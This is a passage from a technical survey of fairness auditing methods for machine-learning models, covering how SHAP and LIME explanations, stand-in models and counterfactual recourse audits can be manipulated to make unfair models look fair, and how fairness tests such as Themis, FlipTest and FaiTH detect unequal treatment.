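Most repairs to LIME and SHAP try to keep the queries close to real data. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) describes methods that draw SHAP's altered copies from the person's neighbourhood, let the user rule out impossible inputs in LIME, or discard copies that look abnormal. Comparing LIME's explanations with and without the user's restrictions can also reveal a discriminatory model. The survey found few defences for explanations of language models, and none that clearly addressed tampering with the data behind the scores. Work on the original weakness has continued, for instance in *SHLIME* (2025).

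In 2026, Rawal and colleagues instead tested explanations after they were produced, using only data from real people. Their check, AXE, takes the feature that an explanation ranks highest for a person and finds the real people closest to that person on that feature alone. It then uses the model's decisions for those people to predict its decision for that person. The explanation's score is the share of people for whom this prediction is right. Because AXE never queries the model on altered inputs, the model's off-data behaviour cannot affect the score.

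On ten models of the kind that Slack and colleagues studied, AXE scored explanations that named the sensitive attribute between 0.96 and 1.00, and those that named the unrelated feature between 0.68 and 0.77. It ranked the correct explanation higher in all ten cases. Two older checks, which alter features and measure the change in output, ranked a wrong explanation higher in three and seven of the ten cases, respectively.

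These cases were easy because each model decided by the sensitive attribute alone. Approving group A and rejecting group B reproduces seven of the lender's ten decisions, while a cut-off on income alone reproduces nine. Such a check would therefore favour an explanation that names income, although the 6 extra points decided three of the ten cases. AXE can show which feature best predicts the decisions, but a feature that ranks second may still matter a great deal to some applicants.

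### Stand-in models that look fair

A company may give the auditor a simpler model that imitates its own, such as a short list of rules, instead of letting the auditor query the real one. *Fairwashing* (2019) introduced the concern that such a stand-in can look fair when the real model is not. The usual test of a stand-in is its *fidelity*, the share of people for whom it gives the same decision as the real model.

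*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) measured how much less unfair a stand-in model can be than the complex model it imitates while still closely matching its predictions. The tests covered four datasets, several kinds of complex model and four group fairness metrics, including demographic parity and equal opportunity. Logistic regressions with less than half the unfairness of the complex model still agreed with it on more than 92% of people in the Adult dataset, 96% in the bank marketing data, 81% in COMPAS and 90% in a dataset of credit card defaults.

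Simple arithmetic shows why this is possible. Suppose the two groups are the same size and the stand-in has fidelity F. If every disagreement favours the same group, the demographic parity gap can change by up to

2(1 − F).

At a fidelity of 92% this is 0.16, and the real models' gap on Adult was 0.16 or 0.17. Fidelity counts all disagreements equally, so it does not show whether most of them are women whom the real model rejects and the stand-in approves.

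Testing a stand-in on new people does not help either. Aïvodji and colleagues repeated the measurements on people who were not used to fit the stand-ins and found nearly the same combinations of fidelity and unfairness. Some stand-ins also agreed closely with other models. On Adult, one that agreed with a neural network on 95% of people agreed with three other kinds of model on 93% to 95%, so a stand-in may keep looking accurate after the company replaces its model.

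The researchers suggest calculating the range of unfairness among all stand-ins of a given fidelity. If the range is narrow, a fair-looking stand-in is reasonable evidence about the real model. The range was wider on Adult than on COMPAS, so the same fidelity is weaker evidence on Adult. An auditor who can see the real model's decisions can compute the gap directly. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that misleading explanations remain possible even when the predictions are public, if the auditor relies on the explanations.

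Baniecki and Biecek describe a user study in which people trusted a model less when its explanation mentioned race or sex, and more when the explanation mentioned features relevant to the task. An explanation from a stand-in model that leaves out the sensitive attribute may therefore lead people to trust the real model more than they should.

### From low scores to low dependence

Auditors often summarize a whole model by averaging the absolute SHAP scores over many people, which can make an attribute look unimportant simply because one group is small. If group B makes up a share p of the lender's applicants and the reference group has the same mix, the average absolute SHAP score for group membership is 12p(1 − p). That is 3 when the groups are equal in size but only 0.12 when group B makes up 1% of applicants, far below income's average of 8.5 over the ten applicants. In both cases, the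 model gives every member of group B 6 points less than an otherwise identical member of group A. Averaging within each group avoids the problem, giving 5.94 for group B when it makes up 1% of applicants.

A score of exactly 0 for every real person isn't enough to show that a model is fair either. Suppose a model uses s and one other feature z, and z happens to equal s for every real applicant, half of whom have s = 1.

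| s | z | Output | Do such applicants exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | no |

For an applicant with s = z = 1, SHAP starts from the average output, 0.5. If it reveals s first, the average moves to 0.55, a change of +0.05. If it reveals z first, the average moves to 0.85, and revealing s then lowers it to 0.8, a change of −0.05. The two changes average to 0, as they do for applicants with s = z = 0, so the SHAP score for s is 0 for everybody. But switching s alone changes every applicant's output by 0.1.

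In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) found a more striking case. The data lie on a ring in two dimensions, and the model's output visibly depends on both features, yet one feature's SHAP score is 0 at every real data point. They also proved that auditors can infer from scores of 0 that a feature is unused if they first shuffle each column of the data separately, which produces combinations that the original data lack. A feature's score is then 0 at every input that the shuffling could produce if and only if the model does not use the feature on any of them. In the example above, the score for s becomes 0.025 in size at all four inputs.

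For scores that are small but not zero, their guarantee is weaker. If the outputs lie between 0 and 1, there are d features and the average score after shuffling is at most ε, then some model that ignores the feature differs from the real one by a mean squared error of less than

d² · ε.

With ten features, an average score of 0.0001 limits the typical (root mean square) difference to 0.1. An average score of 0.01 limits it only to 1, which is no restriction. The result also covers KernelSHAP, the algorithm most people use to approximate SHAP scores, with a small extra error term.

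The average is taken over shuffled inputs, many of which don't describe a real person. A mean squared error of 0.01 could come from a difference of 1 on 1% of the shuffled inputs, and every real applicant could be in that 1%. Bhattacharjee and colleagues were concerned with scientists who discard features, not with fairness audits, and they say that better methods exist for finding unimportant features. Given their result, an auditor can treat a score of exactly 0 as solid evidence, but low scores above 0 remain hard to interpret.

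The guarantee needs off-data inputs, but Rawal and colleagues argue that off-data behaviour should not influence an explanation at all. The two positions answer different questions. In the table above, s and z predict the real applicants' outputs equally well, and only the two rows without applicants show that the model uses both. That matters if anyone with s ≠ z might apply later.

### From independence to fair outcomes

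Even if the auditor could prove that a model never uses sex, its outcomes could still be very unequal. Dimanov and colleagues give an example with one woman and four men, in which the model uses a single ordinary feature and ignores sex. The woman and two of the men deserve the favourable decision, but only the two men get it. The model correctly rejects the other two men.

The true positive rate is 0 out of 1 for women and 2 out of 2 for men, so the equal opportunity gap is 1, the largest possible. Accuracy is 0 out of 1 for women and 4 out of 4 for men, so the equal accuracy gap is also 1. The demographic parity gap is 0.5, and it grows as more deserving men apply. With 96 more, the model approves 98 out of 100 men and the gap is 0.98. Yet switching sex never changes a decision, so g(x) is 0 at every input and the model has neighbourhood fairness at any radius. This five-person example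 proves only that a model with neighbourhood fairness can have such gaps. In practice, the gap depends on how much the groups differ.

An auditor can learn more by comparing the scores of all the features between groups than by looking only at the score for sex. If the SHAP shares have the same joint distribution in both groups, so do their sums, and the demographic parity gap is 0. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proves this and calls the condition *equal treatment*. Even a lender that ignores group membership will fail this strict condition if incomes differ between the groups, so an auditor can use a failure to decide where to look, but not to establish unfairness.

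The converse is false, because differences in the shares can cancel. Suppose a lender's score is income minus twice the debt, both in thousands of dollars, and group B averages 4 less in income and 2 less in debt than group A. The average scores are equal, but lower income reduces group B's average by 4 points relative to group A's and lower debt raises it by 4. *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* (2026) studies such cancellation in models that classify medical images, comparing groups among patients with the same true outcome. It measures the fraction of the total difference in contributions that disappears when they are added up (all of it, in the lender's case). The paper uses this fraction as a diagnostic, not a standard of fairness, because little cancellation is reassuring only if the gaps in outputs and in contributions are also small.

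## Equal cost of reversing a decision as evidence of fairness

Feature-importance scores describe the decision a person received. Auditors also measure how hard that decision would be to reverse. *Recourse fairness* requires that rejected people in both groups need, on average, equally large changes to be approved. If c(x) is the counterfactual that a search finds for a rejected person x, a model is recourse fair when

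|average of d(x, c(x)) in group A − average of d(x, c(x)) in group B| ≤ τ,

where each average covers the group's rejected members and τ is a tolerance. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, use this definition. For the lender, the averages are 4 and about 4.7, so it passes with τ = 1.

The definition does not account for how many people in each group are rejected. In *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) also measure *social burden*, a group's average cost multiplied by its rejection rate. The lender rejects one in five members of group A and three in five of group B, so the burdens are 0.8 and 2.8. The difference of 2 is three times the difference in average cost.

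### Where a search stops

The lender's costs are easy to work out by hand because its score is linear. For other models, finding the nearest approved input exactly may be practical only for certain types, according to a survey by Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*. Common methods instead look for an input x′ that makes this quantity small:

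λ · (f(x′) − 1)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model's predicted probability of the favourable outcome. The first term shrinks as approval becomes more likely, the second shrinks as x′ gets closer to the person's real data, and the weight λ sets the balance between them. In Slack and colleagues' version, the search doubles λ and runs again whenever it ends without an approval.

The search starts at the person's own data and follows the slope downhill. It stops at a *local minimum*, a point from which every small step increases the quantity being minimized. A much lower point may lie on the other side of a small ridge.

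Suppose an applicant has a value of 40 on some feature, and the model approves anyone whose probability is at least 0.5. The probability is 0.20 at 40 and falls to 0.18 at 41. As the value increases from 41, the probability rises steeply and reaches 0.5 at 43. As the value decreases from 41, the probability rises gently and reaches 0.5 only at 25. A search that starts at 40 and moves in the direction of rising probability therefore ends at 25 and reports a cost of 15. A search that starts at 41.5 ends at 43, which is only 3 away from the applicant's real value.

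Both searches use the same model, so the approval at 43 was available in each. A search therefore gives only an upper limit on the true recourse cost. Two groups can have equal average upper limits but very different true costs.

### Four search methods on two datasets

Slack and colleagues studied neural networks for which this happens systematically. They searched for counterfactuals with four methods: the widely used method of Wachter and colleagues, a variant that favours changing few features, a method guided by prototypes (typical approved examples), and DiCE, which generates several different counterfactuals. With DiCE, they generated four and kept the closest.

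One dataset, Communities and Crime, describes US communities by 99 features, and the task is to predict whether a community has violent crime. Low risk is the favourable outcome, and communities with a Black majority are the protected group. The other, German Credit, covers loan applicants, with women as the protected group. Searches on German Credit could change seven numerical features. The researchers trained a separate network for each method and dataset, then compared the two groups' costs with the favoured group's costs when the search started from slightly shifted data. They measured every cost from the person's or community's original data.

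| Dataset | Search method | Protected group | Favoured group | Favoured group, shifted start | Reported reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | Wachter | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 | 20.1 times |
| Communities and Crime | Wachter, few features | 54.16 | 52.05 | 22.59 | 2.3 times |
| Communities and Crime | Prototypes | 22.35 | 22.65 | 8.50 | 2.6 times |
| Communities and Crime | DiCE | 49.62 | 42.63 | 9.57 | 4.5 times |
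| German Credit | Wachter | 5.65 | 5.08 | 3.16 | 1.8 times |
| German Credit | Wachter, few features | 8.35 | 8.59 | 4.12 | 2.0 times |
| German Credit | Prototypes | 10.51 | 13.98 | 4.69 | 2.2 times |
| German Credit | DiCE | 6.31 | 6.81 | 3.38 | 2.0 times |

The methods don't all measure distance in the same way, so the costs are best compared within a row. In the first row, an auditor would see almost identical averages for the two groups, but a shifted start cuts the favoured group's cost by a factor of 20. The shift was small, with the changes to all 99 features adding up to 0.80 when each feature is scaled to a standard deviation of 1. On German Credit, a shifted start roughly halved the cost.

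Accuracy would not have revealed that the networks had been altered. On Communities and Crime, an ordinary network was 81.2% accurate and the altered ones were 77.9% to 81.1% accurate. On German Credit, the ordinary network was 71.1% accurate and the altered ones were 69.0% to 72.0% accurate.

Some of the German Credit results are inconsistent. Slack and colleagues report differences between the groups of 0.75 for Wachter's method and 0.06 for prototypes, but the group averages they report differ by 0.57 and 3.47. The mismatch for Wachter's method hardly matters. For prototypes, a difference of 3.47 is a third of the protected group's average cost, and few auditors would call such costs equal. The reported reductions for these two methods also don't match the favoured group's averages, which give 1.6 and 3.0 instead of 1.8 and 2.2. The evidence that equal costs can mislead therefore comes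 mainly from the Communities and Crime results.

The ordinary networks looked less fair than the altered ones, so an auditor who compared the two on recourse fairness alone would usually have preferred the altered one. On Communities and Crime, the difference between the groups' costs was 3.4 to 3.8 for three of the methods and 24.4 for DiCE. Applying the shift to an ordinary network barely changed the result of Wachter's method, raising the favoured group's average from 19.11 to 21.39.

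Checking whether the counterfactuals were realistic would not have helped either. Slack and colleagues counted how many were outliers compared with real people or communities with the favourable outcome. Counterfactuals from shifted starts were outliers less often than those from ordinary starts.

The costs are measured from the original data, so the favoured group's true average cost is at most 1.76, and the audit's figure of 35.31 was at least 20 times the true figure. The protected group's true average cost could be anywhere up to 35.68, because Slack and colleagues do not report shifted searches for that group. The experiment therefore shows that the audit is unreliable, but not how unequal the true costs were. *Fair Recourse for All* (Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues, 2026) cites the result as costs up to 20 times higher for marginalised groups, but the factor of 20 is a reduction in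 the favoured group's measured cost.

### The true cost is smooth even when the model is not

The nearest counterfactual behaves much better than a search. Leofante and Potyka (2023), in *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity*, prove that if two people receive the same decision, their true costs differ by at most the distance between them:

cost(x₁) ≤ d(x₁, x₂) + cost(x₂)

x₁ could first move to x₂ and then follow x₂'s route to approval. By the triangle inequality, x₁'s shortest route to approval can't be longer than this detour, so the bound holds for any model, however jagged its decision boundary.

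The true recourse cost thus has a Lipschitz constant of 1, which the auditor does not have to take on trust. Suppose the auditor knows the exact cost for every rejected person in the audit set. If each of them moves by at most r within their own group and remains rejected, each group's average cost changes by at most r, and the difference between the averages changes by at most 2r. The auditor can therefore learn something about nearby people from exact costs at the data points, but not from exact decisions there. However, to know that a cost is exact, the auditor must show that no closer point would be approved, and a gradient-based search cannot show that.

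Advice can be unstable even when its cost is stable. Suppose a model rejects values between 0 and 10 on a single feature and approves everything else. Applicants at 4.9 and 5.1 both face a cost of 4.9, but the first must drop to 0 and the second must rise to 10. Ezzeddine and colleagues want similar people to receive similar counterfactuals, and *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) measures instability as the expected distance between a person's counterfactual and that of a slightly altered copy. Both applicants would fail this test even though their counterfactuals were computed exactly and the model treats them symmetrically.

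Leofante and Potyka propose reporting several counterfactuals. If the method returns every approved input whose distance from a person is within ε of the shortest possible, then that person's closest option is also on the list of anyone within ε/2 of them who gets the same decision. That list can be infinite, so their practical version keeps a limited number of clearly different options. In their experiments, this version was more stable than DiCE.

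### Making the search harder to mislead

Slack and colleagues tested three changes that might protect an audit: a different starting point, fewer features in the search and a smaller model. They trained a new altered network for each starting point, so the results show what manipulation was still possible when its owner knew how the auditor would search. The table gives the results for Wachter's method on Communities and Crime.

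| Start of the search | Favoured group | Favoured group, shifted data | Reduction | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original data | 35.31 | 1.76 | 20.1 times | 80.9% |
| Average of the positively predicted data | 42.3 | 2.50 | 16.9 times | 81.4% |
| A random point | 15.7 | 3.79 | 4.3 times | 80.2% |
| The original data plus random noise | 10.3 | 8.59 | 1.2 times | 75.3% |

When noise was added to the starting point of the counterfactual search, the shift made hardly any difference. Slack and colleagues describe this as a gain that comes with lower accuracy, but only the altered network loses accuracy, because an unaltered network's accuracy doesn't depend on how an auditor searches for counterfactuals. The loss may even help the auditor by making an altered network less attractive to its owner.

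Slack and colleagues call noise consistently the most effective option, but their German Credit figures show smaller reductions with a random start for all three methods they tested both ways. Noise was still safer overall, because the largest reduction with noise was 1.4 times across the six combinations of method and dataset, while a random start allowed a reduction of 7.4 times in one case.

An auditor can run many noisy searches per person and keep the lowest cost found. Every successful search gives an upper limit on the true cost, so the lowest is the closest to it. For the applicant at 40, noise with a standard deviation of 2 puts the start above 41 in about 31% of tries, so ten tries would all miss the nearby approval only 2.5% of the time. With 99 features, noise may be much less likely to move the start in the right direction.

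Limiting the search to fewer features also helped. When the researchers randomly removed ten features at a time, from 99 down to 59, the low-cost reversals disappeared with little effect on accuracy. But an auditor who leaves out a feature cannot detect unequal treatment in the cost of changing it. Auditors therefore need a reason for the features they choose, such as whether people can change them.

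Smaller models left less room for a hidden nearby solution. With a quarter of the parameters, the reduction fell substantially, but accuracy dropped from 80% to 72%, a real drawback for the lender. The auditor controls the starting point and the features, but usually not the size of the model.

### Who receives the cheap reversal

One could object that such a model harms no one unless somebody applies the shift, since applicants submit their real data and both groups get equally costly advice. The objection has some force, because the experiments measure what a model makes possible, not what any lender has done.

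But Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) point out in *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* that anyone who knows the shift can make decisions easier to reverse for selected people. In one of their examples, changing a man's recorded age by half a year gets him advice that is much easier to follow. A loan officer could do this for only some customers, and an audit of the original data would still show equal costs. Data errors could have a similar effect by accident. Even if nobody uses the shift, rejected people may receive advice that is many times more demanding than necessary. Luo and Shu (2026), in *Anchoring Bias*, reported a broader version of the problem in multimodal models, which process both images and text. These models can treat groups alike on ordinary inputs but unequally when a chosen pattern is present.

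A lender can also give selective advice without altering its model. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of Alice, a rejected applicant who is told that she would have been approved with a higher income and two more years of work. The lender also found that she would have been approved if she were a man. It should have told her that instead, because its stated rule is to prefer explanations that change fewer features.

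An experiment on the Adult data tested how easily an auditor could detect this. A simulated provider avoided explanations that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When the provider's stated rule was to choose the closest counterfactual, an auditor who reran the code for ten people found explanations that broke the rule. When the rule was to change the fewest features, the auditor found no violations among ten people, because many explanations tied, but found eight among 100.

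Random variation in the search can also be larger than the effect of the provider's selection. Hinns and colleagues therefore put less trust in detecting this selection afterwards than in a standard procedure that the provider fixes in advance and others can reproduce. For recourse fairness, the procedure would specify the search method, its starting points, the distance measure and the features the search may change.

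### Advice that stays valid

A person who follows the advice may still be rejected. Once B3 has reduced a debt of 6 to 5, the score is exactly 30, so any fall in income brings another refusal. Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2021) prove in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* that this is typical. The advice that takes the least effort fails for some arbitrarily small change in the person's data if larger changes always take more effort, any feasible change is also feasible in part, and features influence one another in a standard additive way or not at all. Following that advice takes the person only to the edge of the approved region, so some small change always takes them back out.

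*Generating robust counterfactual explanations* (2023) uses the *recourse invalidation rate*, the share of slightly altered counterfactuals that the model rejects. B3's rate is about 50% when noise is equally likely to raise or lower the score. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) notes that people who must make several changes in a row face more noise, since small deviations accumulate. Equal average costs therefore don't guarantee equal chances that the advice will work.

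Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead look for the lowest-cost advice that works for everyone in a neighbourhood of the person. Suppose each applicant's data may contain errors of up to 1 thousand dollars in total. The most damaging error is a rise in debt of the full thousand, which takes 2 points off the score. A5, B3 and B4 can each make up for this by paying off another thousand dollars of debt. B5's advice already reduces the debt by the full amount, so B5 must earn 2 thousand dollars more.

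| Applicant | Cheapest advice | Advice that tolerates errors up to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A5 | 4 | 5 |
| B3 | 1 | 2 |
| B4 | 6 | 7 |
| B5 | 7 | 9 |

Safer advice raises the cost for everyone, from an average of 4 to 5 in group A and from about 4.7 to 6 in group B, so the difference between the groups grows from 0.67 to 1. An auditor should therefore check recourse fairness for the kind of advice that the lender gives. Safer advice may also not exist, because Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues prove that a model can offer every person a route to approval without any of those routes being robust.

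Of the 35 methods for robust counterfactuals in the survey by Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, only five address small changes in the person's original data, the weakness that Slack and colleagues found. Eighteen protect against later changes to the model, nine against people carrying out the advice imperfectly, and three against disagreement between equally good models. Recent work still focuses mainly on other changes. *ElliCE* (2026), for example, guarantees that advice stays valid across an approximation of the set of models that fit the data about equally well. It also formally guarantees that the advice is unique and stable.

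Making advice robust to model changes can also widen the difference between groups. Ganesh and colleagues ran three methods on 36 datasets from fairness research and measured how often the advice still worked after the owner retrained the model. In most settings, advice that survived more often came with a larger difference in social burden. The difference sometimes kept growing after the advice had become as reliable as it could get. They argue that robust advice steers people towards regions of the data where good outcomes dominate, and that these regions mostly reflect the majority group. These are correlations across settings, but the mechanism is plausible, and the lender's example shows a simpler one.

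Ganesh and colleagues suggest that the model's owner should bear part of the cost. Owners usually train several models before choosing one, and they could choose the one that honours the most past advice. If a randomly chosen new model would approve a person who followed the advice with probability p, the chance that at least one of k such models would is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With three models, this is 0.875 when p = 0.5 but 0.14 when p = 0.05, so the method mainly helps people near the cut-off. The formula also applies to one person at a time, while a lender must use the same model for everyone. In the experiments, choosing among 10 or 100 models made the advice more reliable without making it less fair, but often no single model approved everyone who followed it.

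## Tests that probe the surroundings of the data points

An auditor who can query a model can test it on inputs that no applicant has submitted. These tests differ mainly in how they choose the inputs, and that choice determines what access they need and what unfairness they can miss.

### Switching the attribute on generated inputs

*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) presented a tool called Themis, which needs only query access to the model and a list of its features with their possible values. Themis generates random inputs from the list and queries the model on each, then changes only the sensitive attributes and queries again. The *causal discrimination score* is the share of inputs for which some such change reverses the decision. The test doesn't need the correct decisions, because it only compares the model's answers with each other.

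The researchers tested 20 models trained on the Adult and German credit data, 12 of them designed to avoid discrimination. One of these 12, a decision tree trained not to discriminate by sex, gave men and women favourable predictions at rates only 0.52 percentage points apart, but changing the sex reversed its prediction for 11.27% of inputs. The tree must have favoured men on some inputs and women on others, so the effects nearly cancelled in the group rates. Changing race reversed 38.4% of its predictions, and changing some combination of sex, race and marital status reversed 77.2%.

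These are shares of generated inputs, which can differ a lot from shares of real people. Suppose Themis drew incomes evenly between 0 and 100 thousand dollars and debts evenly between 0 and 20 thousand. The lender treats the two groups differently only when income minus twice the debt is at least 24 thousand and below 30 thousand. This is true of 6% of the generated inputs but of three of the ten real applicants. The score can also be too high, if the unfair inputs don't resemble any real people. Themis can compute the score on records that the user supplies, but then it no longer tests ordinary feature values that are missing from the records.

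Networks often fail on real records too. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found that, on average across four standard datasets, 10.6% of people had a similar input that the network treated differently. The share ranged from 1.1% for age in the bank marketing data to 44.9% for age in COMPAS.

Some auditors switch a protected attribute and then apply a significance test to the changes in predictions, which can hide the model's use of that attribute. In *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025), switching race changed 28 of 10,949 predictions by a logistic regression, 13 in one direction and 15 in the other. The paper uses McNemar's test, which compares those two numbers. Its basic statistic is (13 − 15)² / (13 + 15), or about 0.14, far below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The statistic would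 be 0 if 1,300 predictions had changed in each direction. The test therefore detects a model that consistently favours one group, but not one in which switching race changes many predictions about equally in both directions.

Switching only one attribute also misses discrimination by a model that relies on stand-ins for it. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) changes the attribute together with the features that depend on it, and extracts rules that describe where the decision changes. In a hiring program with known discrimination by ethnicity, it traced the problem to applicants with a college rank between 14.6 and 17.25 and roughly 12 to 15 years of experience. An auditor can see from such a rule which applicants to look at, which isn't possible from a list of unfair inputs. But someone must first decide which features depend on the attribute.

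### Comparing matched people

*FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) avoids unrealistic inputs by pairing each member of one group with a similar member of the other. It uses the pairing with the smallest total penalty, where a pair's penalty grows with the distance between its members. People whose decision differs from their partner's form the *flipset*, which *FlipTest* splits into those who did better than their partner and those who did worse.

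For the lender, the best pairing matches B1 with A1, B2 with A2, and so on. B3 and B4 do worse than their partners, and nobody in group B does better than theirs. A3 has the same income and debt as B3, so the difference in treatment comes from the 6 extra points. But A4 earns 4 thousand dollars more than B4 and owes 2 thousand less, and the lender would reject B4 even if B4 were in group A. The flipset is therefore a list of candidates for investigation, and Black and colleagues treat it that way.

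When the groups are the same size and the pairing is exact, the two parts of the flipset differ in size by the difference in approvals. A model with demographic parity can still have a large flipset if the two parts are about equal. Black and colleagues tested a hiring model that was trained to equalise hiring rates and whose only inputs were work experience and hair length. It hired 30% of 10,000 women and 27% of 10,000 men. It rejected 715 women whose male counterparts it hired, and hired 1,215 women whose counterparts it rejected. The 715 rejected women tended to have shorter hair and more experience than average, because the model used hair length as a proxy for sex. Switching a person's recorded sex would not have changed the model's decisions, because sex was not an input.

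Exact pairings change a lot from sample to sample, so Black and colleagues train a neural network to generate each person's counterpart. This adds noise. When they mapped a group onto an identical group, where no decision should differ, they found 167 flips in one direction and 148 in the other, which they put at about 3% of the data each. In the hiring example, an exact pairing would give a difference of about 300 women between the two parts, while the generated pairing gave 500. Larger effects still stand out. For a model deliberately biased towards narcotics arrests, 1,290 of the 3,683 Black people it rated high-risk had white counterparts rated low-risk, and only four people flipped the other way.

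FlipTest needs query access to the model and data on both groups. Its counterparts resemble real people, so it cannot find unfairness at inputs unlike the data. Black and colleagues assume that nobody is trying to evade the audit. The result also depends on how the auditor matches people. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* compares each woman with several similar people of each sex, and in one experiment the share of women it flagged rose from 16.8% to 21.0% as the comparison group grew from 15 to 100.

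### Searching for the worst nearby case

Other tests look for the similar input on which the model does worst. *Auditing ML Models for Individual Bias and Unfairness* (Xue, Yurochkin and Sun, 2020) starts from the model's *loss*, a measure of error that can be as simple as 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The auditor may move people to similar inputs, within a limit on overall movement, while their true outcomes stay the same. The largest possible rise in average loss is the FaiTH (Fair Transport Hypothesis) statistic. The null hypothesis is that its true value is at most a tolerance δ, and the auditor rejects this hypothesis when the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for that value is above δ.

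For COMPAS, Xue and colleagues set the distance to 0 between defendants who differ only in race or sex, and to infinity between all others. They chose δ = 0.0365, the midpoint of several estimates of the share of US prisoners who are innocent. The table gives averages over 50 random splits of the data.

| Model | FaiTH statistic | Lower confidence bound | Demographic parity gap | Fairness hypothesis |
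|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.26 | rejected |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.08 | rejected |
| Reweighted training data | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.06 | rejected |
| Learned fair representation | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.13 | rejected |
| Logistic regression selected with the test | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 | kept |

The middle three rows show methods designed to reduce group gaps. All three reduced them, but were worse than ordinary logistic regression at treating similar people alike. The reweighted model had a large coefficient on race, so it brought the group rates together by treating otherwise identical defendants of different races differently.

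The test needs only query access, but the features must have finitely many possible values. With the distance chosen for COMPAS, the search can only try each combination of race and sex, so it amounts to attribute switching with a confidence interval. It does not examine an otherwise identical defendant with one more previous arrest.

Because the test uses a loss, it also misses some victims. The lender's decision depends on the group for A3, A4 and B3. Moving A3 to group B turns a correct approval into a wrong refusal, which raises the loss. Moving A4 turns a wrong approval into a correct refusal, and moving B3 turns a wrong refusal into a correct approval, so the loss falls in both cases. The FaiTH statistic is therefore 0.1 rather than 0.3, and it does not count B3, the creditworthy applicant whom the lender refused because of group membership.

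Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical inference for individual fairness*, extended the approach to continuous features such as income. Their search starts at a person's data x and follows the path X(t) given by

dX/dt = ∇[ℓ(f(X), y) − λ d(X, x)²], with X(0) = x.

Here ℓ is the loss, y the person's true outcome, d the similarity measure and λ a penalty for moving away from x. The path moves towards inputs where the model's loss is higher, but the penalty keeps it near x. It stops after a fixed time T. For each person, the auditor divides the loss at the end of the path by the loss at the start, which gives a ratio of at least 1.

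The null hypothesis is that the average ratio in the population is at most 1.25, a tolerance modelled on the four-fifths rule. If the n sampled ratios have average S and standard deviation V, the auditor rejects fairness at the 5% level when

S − 1.645 · V / √n > 1.25.

With 400 people, an average of 1.40 and a standard deviation of 1.2, the left-hand side is 1.30, so the model fails.

Maity and colleagues applied the test to four models of the Adult data, none of which received race or sex as an input. The similarity measure ignored directions in the data that predict race or sex. In ten repetitions, the test rejected an ordinary neural network every time, with an average statistic of 3.68. A model trained for group fairness scored worse, at 5.71. Removing the sensitive directions from the data before training reduced the statistic to 1.66, but the test still rejected nine of the ten models.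 A network trained for individual fairness scored 1.02 and passed every time, but its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each true outcome) was 76.5%, against 81.7% for the ordinary network.

This test needs the model's gradients, and Maity and colleagues consider it best suited to investigators inside the company. It controls false alarms for any stopping time, but a short search lets unfair models pass, so they recommend running it for as long as the computing budget allows. They used 500 steps. More steps may not help if the search starts where the gradient is almost zero, as it is at s = 0 on the steep curve from earlier. *fAux* (2022) notes that a search over a neighbourhood turns into a bound on the gradient as the radius shrinks to zero, so very small searches share the weakness of local sensitivity. Averaging can also hide individual cases. If 99 people have a ratio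 of 1 and one person has a ratio of 20, the average is 1.19 and the model passes.

Software engineers have also developed searches that collect as many unfair inputs as possible. *Contexts Matter* (2024) found that Aequitas, ADF and EIDIG were the most popular among 53 studies. ADF and EIDIG use the model's gradients. *MAFT* (2024) estimates the gradients from queries alone and finds about as many unfair cases, so an auditor who can only query the model loses little. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) compared six searches on the Adult and COMPAS datasets, and NeuronFair generally did best. For age in the Adult data, between 25% and 39% of the inputs that the searches generated were unfair.

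Those percentages measure how well a search concentrates on areas where unfair cases occur, not how often the model is unfair to applicants. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) points out that such tests typically report that unfair cases exist without measuring the significance of differences between groups. Searches may also take many queries, and Ajarra and Basu warn that audits based on freely chosen queries can let an outsider reconstruct the model, so a company has a legitimate reason to limit such queries.

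PyFair, a newer tool from *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025), joins two copies of a network and uses a constraint solver to search for a pair of inputs that differ in the sensitive attribute and receive different decisions. The researchers ran it on networks that had been retrained on unfair cases found by ADF and EIDIG. The measured bias of these networks had fallen in random samples, but PyFair still found at least one unfair pair in each. On a separate credit network, it solved 2,091 constraint problems without finding a pair or showing that none existed. PyFair needs the network's weights and works less well on more complex networks.

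### Testing an explanation at nearby inputs

An auditor can probe explanations in the same way. Let e(x) be the list of feature-importance scores at x. A simple measure of the explanation's instability within radius r is the largest value of

‖e(x′) − e(x)‖

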